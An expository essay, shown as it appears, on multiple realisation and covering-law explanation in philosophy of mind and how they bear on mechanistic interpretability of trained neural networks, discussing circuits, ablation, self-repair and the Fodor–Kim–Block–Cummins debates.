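# Multiple realisation and probabilistic explanation in neural network interpretability

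## What is being explained in a trained network, and what is multiple realisation?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding out how its internal parts produce its behaviour. Multiple realisation is an older idea from the philosophy of mind that different physical structures can produce the same mental state or perform the same function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced it to that field in the 1960s by pointing out that an octopus and a human can presumably both feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. The same issue arises in neural networks, where it is easier to study by experiment. Two networks trained with the same recipe can score equally well on a task and still differ inside, which makes it unclear how far an explanation of one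 applies to the other.

### Weights, activations and training runs

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function *f*. With two inputs, its output is

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

where *b* is one more stored number. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The outputs of the units, their activations, change with every input. A language model is a network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Most language models are transformers, which combine attention layers, whose components (attention heads) move information from one position in the text to another, with so-called MLP layers, which process the information at each position.

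A training run sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, feeds the network examples, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Changing only the seed produces a different network.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation exactly for any input. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for the brain. Yet *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that although people understand the substrate of these models well, it remains hard to say what individual weights are for or what procedure leads to a decision. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that one could in principle write out a whole model as a single mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining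 why the network behaves as it does in a particular context. Saying that the network multiplies matrices, for example, doesn't explain why it gets one answer right and another wrong, because it does so in both cases. Examining the units one at a time doesn't help much either, since a typical neuron takes part in many seemingly unrelated jobs.

### What one might want explained

Interpretability researchers have a favourite test sentence: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". A competent model continues with "Mary". They call the task indirect-object identification, and it can prompt at least four different questions:

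- Why did this network produce "Mary" just now?
- Why does this network regularly pick the name that has occurred only once?
- How do many networks, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 models and the separate Pythia family, all come to have this capacity?
- Why does training on next-token prediction produce networks that have it?

An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A trace of the activations behind a single output of "Mary" might satisfy an engineer fixing a bug, but reveal no general rule. An account of training might show that any large enough network would acquire the capacity, but not mention any of the network's components. Multiple realisation causes the most difficulty for the question about many networks, because the answer has to hold for networks that nobody has examined yet.

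Explanations also differ in what they cite. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by the parts of the system, what they do and how they are organised. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model worked out Texas on the way or had memorised the answer. They built a more readable stand-in for the model and picked out groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". Features are elements of the stand-in that often respond to one recognisable concept. The resulting diagram was only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it there by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered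 "Sacramento". This shows that a Texas step helps to produce the original answer, though a shortcut operates alongside it. The example is a hand-picked success, and the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A behavioural explanation accounts for a network's outputs by the inputs, the training task or some trait that people attribute to the network, without referring to its parts. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could count the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains this result by the training task. A network that has learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and "30" presumably turns up more often than "29". The same reasoning applies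 to decoding a simple cipher, where GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Users can predict where the network is likely to fail from this explanation without knowing anything about its components.

I would be easy to make too much of the contrast.

 

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network's behaviour suggests which mechanisms to look for, and that a part of the network explains something only once someone has shown its effect on the outputs. The Dallas experiment fits their view because the decisive observation was a word the model produced.

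### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) say that researchers usually first find the smallest part of the network that drives the behaviour, then assign an algorithm to it. Researchers can succeed at the first stage, for example by identifying which attention heads matter, and still have little idea what those heads compute.

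The main tool for finding circuits is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes. A researcher may set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or paste in the value it had on some unrelated text. If the network then stops outputting "Mary", the head mattered. The head may also have mattered even if the output stays the same, because other components may have made up for the loss.

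### Realisation and its levels

A realiser is a lower-level structure that produces a given higher-level function or state in a given system. Multiple realisation means that different structures produce the same function or state. For example, a spring trap and a glue trap both catch mice, but knowing how the spring works does not explain how the glue works. Water is the standard contrast, because all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Memory seems to be multiply realised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of humans, whose memories depend on the hippocampus, and bees, whose memories depend on quite different structures called mushroom bodies.

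Sun and Toneva constructed a clear computing example of multiple realisation. The task is to check whether a list of *n* numbers contains each of 1 to *n* exactly once, so that with *n* = 3 the list [3, 1, 2] passes and [1, 2, 2] fails. One method sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3. Another looks for duplicates, because a list of *n* entries with only *n* possible values and no repeats must contain them all. Sun and Toneva hard-coded six transformers for lists of ten numbers, four of which sort and two of which count, and generated a hundred variants of each with different architectures and weights. All six hundred reached at least 96% accuracy, so one cannot tell from a test score which ones sort.

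The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes its representations and procedure, and the implementational level describes the physical structure that carries out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists its three levels as the theory of addition, the routine of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors. Multiple realisation can occur between each level and the one below it. In the permutation networks, sorting and counting algorithms both compute the same function, and a hundred networks implement each of the six programs.

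We can choose what to treat as the bottom level of a neural network. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts software and chips there, while Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits there. Neurons and circuits are the better choice for interpretability, because running the same weights on another chip doesn't create a new mechanism to explain.

Whether a function counts as multiply realised also depends on grain, meaning how finely one describes the function or the structure. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the table of weights, but the network still does the same sums in different places. Hardly anyone would call that a second mechanism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats multiple realisability as part of what it means to describe a system more coarsely, since a coarse description groups different implementations together.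 This does not imply that the function could run in any material. If the paper is right, it is easy to find some difference between implementations of the same function. It is harder to establish whether those implementations form a kind, meaning a class whose members have enough in common that what researchers learn from some extends to the rest.

Philosophers also distinguish multiple realisation, which concerns actual cases, from multiple realisability, which concerns possible ones. Putnam's successors often argued from hypothetical cases such as Martians and androids. With neural networks, researchers can look for actual cases by retraining a network from a different random seed and comparing the two.

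### Three situations that look alike

"Same behaviour, different mechanism" can describe several different states of affairs, and the evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Different systems may perform the same function. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each network tracked whether a string of binary digits had so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. To find out which units carried the running answer, He and colleagues replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output followed the new input. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is multiple realisation at the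 level of units. The number of units alone doesn't show whether the networks also follow different algorithms.

A single system may instead have backup mechanisms that produce the same output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer in a language model causes another to compensate by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) quantifies this compensation. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has then made up about 0.3, so a researcher who looked only at the drop would estimate the head's contribution at less than half its real size.

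*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) casts doubt on whether these routes really wait in reserve. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened a signal that earlier researchers had deleted. A reserve component should do nothing new until the signal fails, and then switch on. But in four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 downstream elements tested responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those consistently tended to work against it. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair. The 81 elements were chosen for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. If this account is right, though, at least some apparent spare routes are part of one mechanism that was already active before the signal was removed.

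Finally, several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests even when there is only one network and one mechanism. This is called non-identifiability. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that the standard methods can match one circuit to several algorithms and one algorithm to several circuits.

If two groups study two networks and publish different circuits for the same task, the networks may differ. Each network may instead contain both circuits, and each group may have stopped after finding one. Or either circuit might have passed the tests on either network, in which case the disagreement comes from the tests and is not evidence about the networks.

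### Why laws come into it

For decades, the most influential account of scientific explanation was the covering-law model, developed mainly by Carl Hempel. On this model, explaining an event requires deriving it from at least one general law and the starting conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deriving Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities.

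A generalisation can be true without explaining its instances. In Hempel's example, even if all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, this does not explain why any one of them is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does explain why a particular gas expanded. Philosophers have never agreed on what distinguishes laws from other true generalisations, but people expect a law to be projectible, meaning that observed cases support it for unobserved ones.

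Multiple realisation seems to threaten generalisations from some networks to others. Suppose that in twenty networks the capacity to identify indirect objects depends on a certain arrangement of heads, and we infer that the same will be true of a twenty-first. If the capacity has only one realiser, the inference resembles the one about gases. If it has many, the generalisation may be more like the one about the school board, which is true of the recorded cases but no guide to the next. Listing every realiser, as "A or B or C", might save the generalisation, but Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that such a list would almost certainly not name a kind in any physical science or appear in one of its laws. Fodor used this point to defend psychology against reduction to physics. Jaegwon Kim used it against psychology itself, arguing that kinds with such mixed realisers cannot support laws.

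The covering-law model is disputed. Biologists and economists explain a great deal with generalisations that have exceptions, and some philosophers conclude that explanation does not require laws. Mechanistic explanation, as Millière and Buckner present it, reveals the causal structure behind a phenomenon without needing to subsume it under a law. Robert Cummins held that psychology explains capacities by analysing them into simpler ones. Still, a mechanism found in one network explains that network, and researchers need some reason to extend the result to a network trained from a different random seed.

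If different networks exercise the same capacity by different internal means, can one explanation cover them all, or must each network be explained separately? And if no general law covers them all, could a probabilistic explanation still be a good one?

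## Does multiple realisation rule out general laws?

Philosophers first used multiple realisation to defend psychology's independence from the physical sciences. Their target in the 1960s was the theory that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, quotes a 1967 passage in which Putnam explains what this theory requires for pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical-chemical state when they feel pain, and no creature incapable of pain could possibly be in that state. Putnam argued that there is no such state. Many later philosophers thought the matter didn't depend on evidence about octopuses. They held a view called functionalism, which defines pain only by its typical causes, its effects and its links to other mental states, and so leaves open what pain is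 made of.

### Why Fodor thought economics would not reduce to physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point to every science other than basic physics. Suppose economics has a law that situations of kind *S*₁ bring about situations of kind *S*₂. To reduce it to physics, in the strict sense that Fodor attacked, one needs a physical law from *P*₁ to *P*₂, plus two "bridge laws" that match each economic kind to a physical one:

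$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1 \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2 \qquad P_1 \rightarrow P_2$$

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more gold, people hoard the one with more gold and spend the other. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Every such exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But a physical description that fits all of them would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every possible form of money. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if all of these belonged to a single physical kind.

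If physics has a law for wampum, a law for dollar bills and so on, then joining them with "or" gives a true statement about all money. Fodor agreed that the statement would be true but denied that it would be a law. For example, it may be a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat, but hardly anyone would add a further law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat.

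Fodor was still a physicalist in that he held each particular event in economics or psychology to be a physical event, but he denied that the *types* of event in those sciences match types in physics. He thought this explains why their laws have exceptions. If one way of realising *S*₁ has no lawful connection to any way of realising *S*₂, the higher-level law fails in that case, though no law of physics does. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they could no longer say anything general about money.

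### Jade and projectibility

Kim accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that mental states have many different realisers. He also agreed that a list of very different realisers can't figure in laws, but complained that nobody had explained why. Fodor counted something as a kind if it figures in a science's laws, then excluded the lists from laws because they aren't kinds. Fodor had admitted that this was circular and that he didn't know how to avoid it. To avoid the circle, Kim appealed to projectibility.

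Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once took it to be one. "Jade is green" looks like a law, and it seems to cover hypothetical cases: if this pebble were jade, it would be green. But suppose we checked the records of millions of green jade samples and found that every one was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but, Kim argued, none about nephrite. All those samples are positive instances of "jade is green", but they don't support it as instances are supposed to support a law.

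Kim backed this up with a more general argument. Suppose every *F* examined so far has been *G*. Each of those *F*s is also *F* or *H*, whatever *H* may be. If we could project over such mixed classes, our observations would confirm that everything that is *F* or *H* is *G*. That entails that all *H*s are *G*, so we would have confirmed a claim about *H*s without examining any. Block (1996) gives a medical version in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it has also helped 50,000 people with arthritis or lupus, but their records are no evidence about whether it helps with lupus.

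The argument shouldn't rule out laws about every kind that can be described with an "or", because any kind can be described that way. Emeralds, for example, are African emeralds or non-African emeralds, and nobody thinks we need a separate law for each. Kim answered that an "or" is a problem only when it joins things that aren't similar enough to each other, and African emeralds are presumably similar enough to the rest. Chemists have a good idea of which similarity matters for minerals, since a mineral's microscopic structure determines most of the properties that interest them.

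### From jade to pain

Now let *N*ₕ, *N*ᵣ and *N*ₘ be the states that realise pain in humans, reptiles and (imaginary) Martians. If these are all the realisers there are, then by the laws of nature a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of them:

$$\text{pain} \leftrightarrow N_h \lor N_r \lor N_m$$

Fodor said the right-hand side was too mixed to be a kind. Kim asked why the left-hand side is any better, since it picks out the same creatures in every physically possible situation, and the single word "pain" doesn't make those creatures any more alike.

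Functionalists reply that pain is a "second-order" property, the property of having some state or other that plays the pain role, and that this more abstract property is legitimate. Kim answered that having one of the states *N*ₕ, *N*ᵣ or *N*ₘ is the same thing as having *N*ₕ or *N*ᵣ or *N*ₘ, so the property is still a list of alternatives. Fodor had also suggested that one can't always swap equivalent terms after the words "it is a law that". According to Kim, this suggestion locates the problem but doesn't solve it.

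Block noticed a gap here. Someone who doesn't know that two properties always occur together can be justified in projecting one and not the other. So Kim needs an objective notion of evidence, one that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and Block is willing to grant him that.

Kim's test case was the generalisation that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed it many times in humans. If it holds in humans because of how their brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired quite differently, Kim saw no reason to expect it to hold in Martians. This reasoning relies on what he called the Physical Realization Thesis. Under this thesis, a mental state occurs in a system exactly when suitable physical conditions do, and the regularities among mental states are due to regularities among their realisers. He thought most functionalists were already committed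 to it.

He then gave a more direct argument, which doesn't mention jade:

1. When a physical state realises a mental state on some occasion, that instance of the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. (Kim called this the Causal Inheritance Principle.)
2. Things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.
3. The realisers of a mental state are of different causal kinds.
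4. So the instances of a mental state don't form one causal kind, and mental kinds are not scientific kinds.

Kim defended the first premise by saying that denying it would mean accepting causal powers that appear magically at the higher level, with no source at any lower level. He took the second premise to be common ground, and noted that Fodor had recently endorsed something like it. The third premise is multiple realisation itself, in the strong form its supporters favour. Kim also suggested that the two arguments are connected because causal powers involve laws, and laws have to be projectible. He admitted that he hadn't worked out this link precisely.

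### What Kim would put in psychology's place

None of this was meant to put psychology on a par with astrology. Kim thought that psychology would break up into several sciences, each of them respectable. Take some type of physical structure *S*, for instance the human nervous system. For each mental state *M*ᵢ, there could be a bridge law that holds only in systems of that type:

$$S \rightarrow (M_i \leftrightarrow P_i)$$

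Any system with structure *S* is in *M*ᵢ exactly when it is in physical state *P*ᵢ. With a full set of such statements, one could derive the laws of human psychology from human neurobiology. Kim called this a local reduction. If the same psychological theory were also true of reptiles and Martians, it would need two more local reductions, and its laws would have a different explanation in each case. One could still form a universal psychology by combining the local ones, but would have to be careful about applying results from one to another.

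Kim's argument is compatible with the existence of pain. He said we can either accept mixed kinds and count pain as one, or say that "pain" expresses a useful concept that doesn't correspond to a single property in nature. On the second option, pain is in the same position as jade, tables and adding machines. Many tables exist even though there are no laws about tables as such.

A fairly obvious problem for local reduction is that members of a species differ. People's brains vary, and one person's brain changes as it develops or recovers from an injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists look for the neural basis of a mental state across a whole species because they believe, probably with good reason, that the differences aren't huge. If they are wrong, he argued, the structure types are narrower than species, perhaps too narrow to be worth researching, but each person's psychology still reduces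 to that person's neurobiology. He called it a fortunate and contingent fact that humans are similar enough for a human psychology to be possible. Even in humans, he expected detailed psychological laws to be statistical or to hold only other things being equal.

This is consistent, but it gives up an advantage of his jade argument, which appealed to what chemists would and wouldn't infer from a drawer of samples. He would defend local reduction even if there were no scientific practice to appeal to.

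### Do members of a kind have to share all their powers?

McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, argued that Kim's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Kim wrote that instances of a mental state with the same physical base must go under one kind, and instances with different bases under distinct kinds. This could mean that *some* causal classification sorts them this way, or that *every* causal classification does. The weaker claim may well follow from Causal Inheritance, but it still allows another classification to put all pains together. Kim needs the stronger claim, which doesn't follow. An instance of pain has all the causal powers of its realiser, but a classification can use a few of those powers and ignore the rest. For example, astronomers classify something as an orbiting body by its mass, position and motion, regardless of what it is made of or whether anything lives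 on it.

McClamrock's best example is a variable in a running program. The variable may move from one memory address to another, or from fast memory to disk, and the machine may compress it along the way. The physical states that realise it typically have no common feature that distinguishes them from the states that realise other variables. They count as the same variable because of their role in the program. Conversely, the same processor operation can set a carry digit at one moment and add a letter to a line of text at another.

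McClamrock seems to be right about the logic. Kim's second premise requires only *similar* causal powers, and two states can be similar in some powers while differing in many others, so Kim's conclusion does not strictly follow.

Kim can still reply with the jade example, though. The definition of a functional kind guarantees the powers that all its instances share. We only call something a variable if it holds a value for the program to read and change, so it isn't much of a discovery that the next variable does this too. We want to know whether anything *else* we learn from the variables we have studied is also true of new ones, and often it won't be. For example, the time it takes to read a variable depends on whether it is in fast memory or on disk, so timings from one are a bad guide to the other. The example of orbiting bodies is also less helpful than it looks. A rock and a ball of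 gas differ in chemistry but can have mass in exactly the same sense, so the property that the laws of motion use isn't multiply realised.

Block discusses a possible counterexample from physics, suggested by the philosopher Hartry Field. Mechanics has laws about rigid bodies, but the forces that keep glass rigid differ from those in ice, so rigidity appears to be a multiply realised property with laws of its own. Block thinks Kim could reply by distinguishing ideal rigidity from real rigidity. A body is ideally rigid if all its points stay at fixed distances from one another. The laws are about this geometric property, which glass and ice simply *have*. Real rigidity, which gives way under enough stress, does depend on the material, and it gives way differently in different materials.

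McClamrock's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that Kim drew a sweeping conclusion about scientific kinds without examining any of the moderately successful higher-level sciences, such as genetics. Kim's only worked example outside the mental was jade. McClamrock accepts Kim's point about jade, but the fact that some mixed classes are useless to science doesn't show that all of them are.

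### How mixed are the realisers?

Block questions the third premise, which Kim took from his opponents, that the realisers of a mental state are thoroughly heterogeneous. He argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making anything that does a given job. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world a thing needs more structure than a teacup has to do either. He guesses, in what he admits is a shot in the dark, that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think. There may be many ways to build a thinker, but they would be alike in some respects because they would all have to satisfy the same constraints.

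Natural selection, learning and deliberate design can also produce the same result from different materials. Pens, for example, work on various principles, but you can be fairly confident that the next one you pick up won't dissolve in its own ink. Block doesn't think these forces would produce deep similarities on their own, because selection for eyes, for example, depends only on whether they work. They might when combined with the Disney Principle, because evolution has to build eyes from the limited range of transparent materials available.

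Block then divides the properties of a mental state into two groups. Some result from selection, learning or design working within these limits, and he expects creatures that are built differently to share them. The others are quirks of a particular realisation. For example, after losing a hand, some people feel touches on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek lie next to each other. There is no reason to expect this in a creature with a different layout.

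His example of the first group is a finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, and the probability that it does so falls off roughly exponentially:

$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two stimuli in an abstract space of perceived similarity, and *k* is a constant. The curve fits data from pigeons judging colours and people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build this curve into it. Block expects to find the curve in the next evolved creature we come across, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

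If that's right, what we learn about one perceiver will be a good guide to others for some properties and a poor one for the rest. Block concludes that being a kind is relative to the property one wants to project, and that it comes in degrees. He applies this to jade as well. Jadeite and nephrite look enough alike for people to have put both under one name, and there must be some limit on how a stone can come to look like that. So a million green pieces of jadeite give us some reason, though not much, to expect green nephrite.

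Kim could reply that Block concedes a lot. Block agrees that realisation quirks don't carry over, doubts that there is a science of all possible perception, and admits that we don't know how strong the constraints are, so we don't know how wrong Kim is. Kim could add that Shepard's curve is a rather special case. By Block's own account, it's the sort of result one can reach largely by thinking, without much experiment, and most of psychology isn't like that. Block himself suggests that the fact that pens reliably share a set of features hardly shows that *being a pen* causes anything. So perhaps kinds that support good predictions aren't the same as kinds that cause things, and Kim could keep his claim about the second sort.

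Even so, Block seems to me...

 to have the better of it on generalisation. Once it depends on the evidence how far a finding carries over, no argument from multiple realisation alone can show that it never will.

Daniel Weiskopf, in *The Functional Unity of Special Science Kinds* (2011), also defends functional kinds with mixed realisers. He draws on comparisons of early vision across species, where different physiological mechanisms converge on the same functional properties, and he holds that general constraints on how minds evolve are compatible with multiple realisation. Kim could respond that if the mechanisms share the causal organisation that matters, they are no more mixed than African and non-African emeralds. If they don't share it, he could add, we shouldn't expect the similarity to extend beyond what researchers have already measured. A defender of functional kinds can accept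 the first half of this reply and add that physiologists would never have grouped these mechanisms together, because their shared organisation is apparent only in a functional description. The two sides then disagree less about which generalisations hold than about which science should be credited with them.

### Fodor's answer, and why it is incomplete

Fodor replied to Kim in *Special sciences* (1997). According to Block, part of the reply was that the list of minerals that could be jade is closed, containing only jadeite and nephrite, while the list of realisers of pain is open, because there could be silicon creatures in pain even if there are none now. But Block points out that an open list looks even less projectible than a closed one, so the distinction strengthens Kim's argument.

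In passages quoted in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer 2009), Fodor also argued that the existence of special sciences is evidence that stable large-scale regularities arise from very different physical mechanisms. He admitted that he had no idea why this happens, but he thought that whether there are laws about pain depends on the world, not on philosophers.

Kim replies that psychology's successes are in *human* psychology, and that human brains are fairly uniform. Block finds this reply quite implausible for economics and computer science, where the materials obviously vary and people still seem to discover generalisations.

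Loewer does not follow Kim here, but he objects that Fodor leaves a mystery. If the laws of physics fix how every particle in an economy moves, and Gresham's law is a further law over and above them, then it is unexplained why the particles always move in ways that satisfy both. Loewer considers that picture immensely implausible. He contrasts it with a more modest one, on which the special sciences add no further laws but use their own concepts and evidence to describe patterns that the physical laws already produce. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws of heredity without any idea how physics gives rise to them.

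The modest picture is enough for most of what Fodor wanted. A pattern can hold across mixed realisers without any new causal powers, which is consistent with Kim's Causal Inheritance Principle, and we can still gather evidence for the pattern and project it. But we need some reason to think the pattern will continue in realisers we haven't examined. Block's constraints and forces of convergence might provide one.

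### If the argument applied to networks

Kim's paper isn't about trained networks, so what follows applies his argument and isn't a claim he makes. If the argument is sound, generalisations about how networks do something should hold only within a structure type. The two natural candidates for the type are the architecture and the algorithm the network has learned.

The hard-coded transformers discussed earlier check whether a list contains each number exactly once, some by sorting and others by counting. In Kim's terms, "permutation checker" is like "jade", and the sorters and counters are like jadeite and nephrite. All of them accept [3, 1, 2], but this follows from the definition of a permutation checker. If someone studied only the sorters and found that a certain kind of damage to the sorting step makes them accept invalid lists, this would be no evidence about the counters, which have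 no sorting step.

Architecture doesn't seem to be the right basis for dividing networks into structure types. The variants of a single sorting program had different architectures, so dividing by architecture would separate networks that work in the same way. It could also group networks that work differently, if two training runs with the same architecture can produce different algorithms. Dividing by learned algorithm handles both cases better. However, different arrangements of weights can realise the same algorithm, and it isn't clear what would stop a strict follower of Kim from dividing further. If the division continued until no two networks shared a type, each interpretability result would be about a single set of trained weights.

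Kim allowed that one system might have alternative mechanisms for the same state, in which case the physical side of the local bridge law joins those alternatives with "or". The jade problem could then arise even within a single network. If a backup attention head takes over when the first fails, what researchers learn about the first head may not be true of the second.

Block's reply applies here too. Networks that learn from similar text with the same objective are under similar pressures, a bit like animals that face the same problem, so some findings might carry over even when the internal mechanisms differ. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 is a plausible example, if it comes from learning to predict text. The position of a particular attention head is more like the hand and the cheek. Experiments are needed to find out how much separately trained networks differ inside.

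If they differ a lot, Kim's local generalisations are less useful in practice, even where true. Before an engineer can apply a finding about sorters to a new network, she has to know that the network is a sorter, and she can't learn this from its test scores. She would have to examine its internals, which is much of the work that the generalisation was supposed to save.

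## Can a capacity be explained without laws?

Kim's argument that multiply realised kinds can't support laws threatens psychology's explanations only if those explanations rely on laws. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described another way to explain what a system can do, by breaking the ability down into simpler ones. He applied this idea to psychology in his book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983), where he argued that loyalty to the covering-law model had given philosophers a distorted picture of what psychologists do. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), he doubted that laws explain anything in the way the model requires.

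### Laws as things to explain

Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits, here in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

$$\lambda = 3645.6\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

If *n* is 3, the result is about 6,562, and hydrogen does have a red line there. Larger whole numbers give further lines. These observations confirm the formula, but nobody thinks it explains why the lines are where they are. Defenders of the covering-law model agree, and have looked for a criterion that separates formulas like Balmer's from laws that do explain. Cummins points out that they haven't found one that philosophers widely accept, and he suspects that there is no difference to find, since a law describes what happens and we still have to find out why.

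Cummins thinks this is easy to see in psychology. According to the Law of Effect, roughly, animals repeat behaviour that has brought them a reward. If a pigeon pecks a key more often once pecking produces food, citing the Law of Effect just restates the observation in more general terms. He compares this to the doctors in Molière who explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Similarly, in the McGurk effect, people who listen to one consonant while watching a mouth form another tend to hear something like the consonant the mouth appears to make. No psychologist would cite the McGurk effect to explain why someone misheard, because the effect is just that mishearing.

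Cummins treats psychology's laws as effects, meaning regularities in a system's behaviour that themselves need explaining. Physicists use the word in the same way. Citing the photoelectric effect does not explain it, and Einstein won his Nobel Prize for providing the explanation.

Psychology has effects where physics has laws of motion because a psychological law holds only of systems with a particular constitution and organisation. Cummins calls such laws "laws in situ". Newton's laws apply to everything that moves, so no special structure could explain why things obey them. Listing the regularities of the liver or the petrol engine as axioms would be odd, since we want to know how the parts of a liver or an engine produce them. Scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and training data, would presumably be laws in situ too.

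### Predicting without understanding

On the covering-law model, explanations and predictions have the same form, since both are derivations from laws. Cummins argues that we can have either without the other. For centuries people have predicted the tides from tables, and Newton's explanation of the tides did not improve the predictions. A Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, illustrates explanation without prediction. A table specifies what the machine does in each of its internal states. Someone with the table can explain everything the machine can do, but can't predict what it will do next without knowing its current state.

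Trained networks, whose outputs anyone can compute from the weights, are an extreme case of prediction without understanding.

However, the tides also show a weakness in Cummins's later position. Newton explained them by the moon's gravity, and it's hard to see how that explanation would work without the law of gravitation. In 1975 Cummins accepted that general laws can explain simple dispositions. His example was the tendency of some objects to rise when released under water. Archimedes' principle, which covers all submerged objects, explains this tendency. The water pushes an object up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, so an object that weighs less than that water rises. The 1975 view, on which laws explain some simple dispositions and a different method explains complex abilities, is enough for psychology and seems easier to defend than the claim that laws never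 explain.

### How functional analysis works

For Cummins, psychology mainly has to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or planning. A capacity is what a system can do under suitable conditions. It resembles the solubility of salt, which would dissolve if put in water. But with many psychological capacities, even the conditions and the result are hard to state. We don't need experiments to discover that people can understand Chinese, but it is hard to specify exactly what that involves.

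A functional analysis explains a capacity in roughly these steps:

1. Specify the capacity, ideally by saying which inputs lead to which outputs.
2. Find simpler capacities that could make it up.
3. Describe how they are organised, for example in a flow chart, so that exercising them in that organisation amounts to exercising the original capacity.
4. Repeat this for any of the simpler capacities that still seem puzzling, until the physical structure of the system can explain the ones that remain.

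An assembly line has the capacity to produce a car because each worker or machine can do one fairly simple job, and doing these jobs in the right order produces a car. To multiply 27 by 32 on paper, you need to know how to multiply single digits, carry, shift a row to the left and add. The multiplication gives 54 and 810, which add up to 864. Neither explanation uses a law about people or cars.

On the assembly line, the simpler capacities belong to separate parts of the system, but they don't have to. Someone who bakes a cake by following a recipe does all the stirring and pouring herself, and as far as anyone knows, no part of your brain is dedicated to multiplying 2 by 7. Cummins wanted to keep the analysis of a capacity distinct from the analysis of a system into components, but he insisted that a complete theory has to show how the system realises the simplest capacities on the list.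 Without that, we have no reason to think we have described how *this* system does the job.

### Two machines that multiply

Cummins illustrates the difference between a capacity and an effect with two machines. Both can multiply any two numbers. One uses the partial-products method that children learn at school, writing a row for each digit of the multiplier and then adding the rows. The other simply adds *N* to itself as many times as the multiplier requires. The amount of work grows differently in each:

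| Multiplier of *N* | Rows, with partial products | Copies of *N*, with repeated addition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 | 2 | 24 |
| 99 | 2 | 99 |
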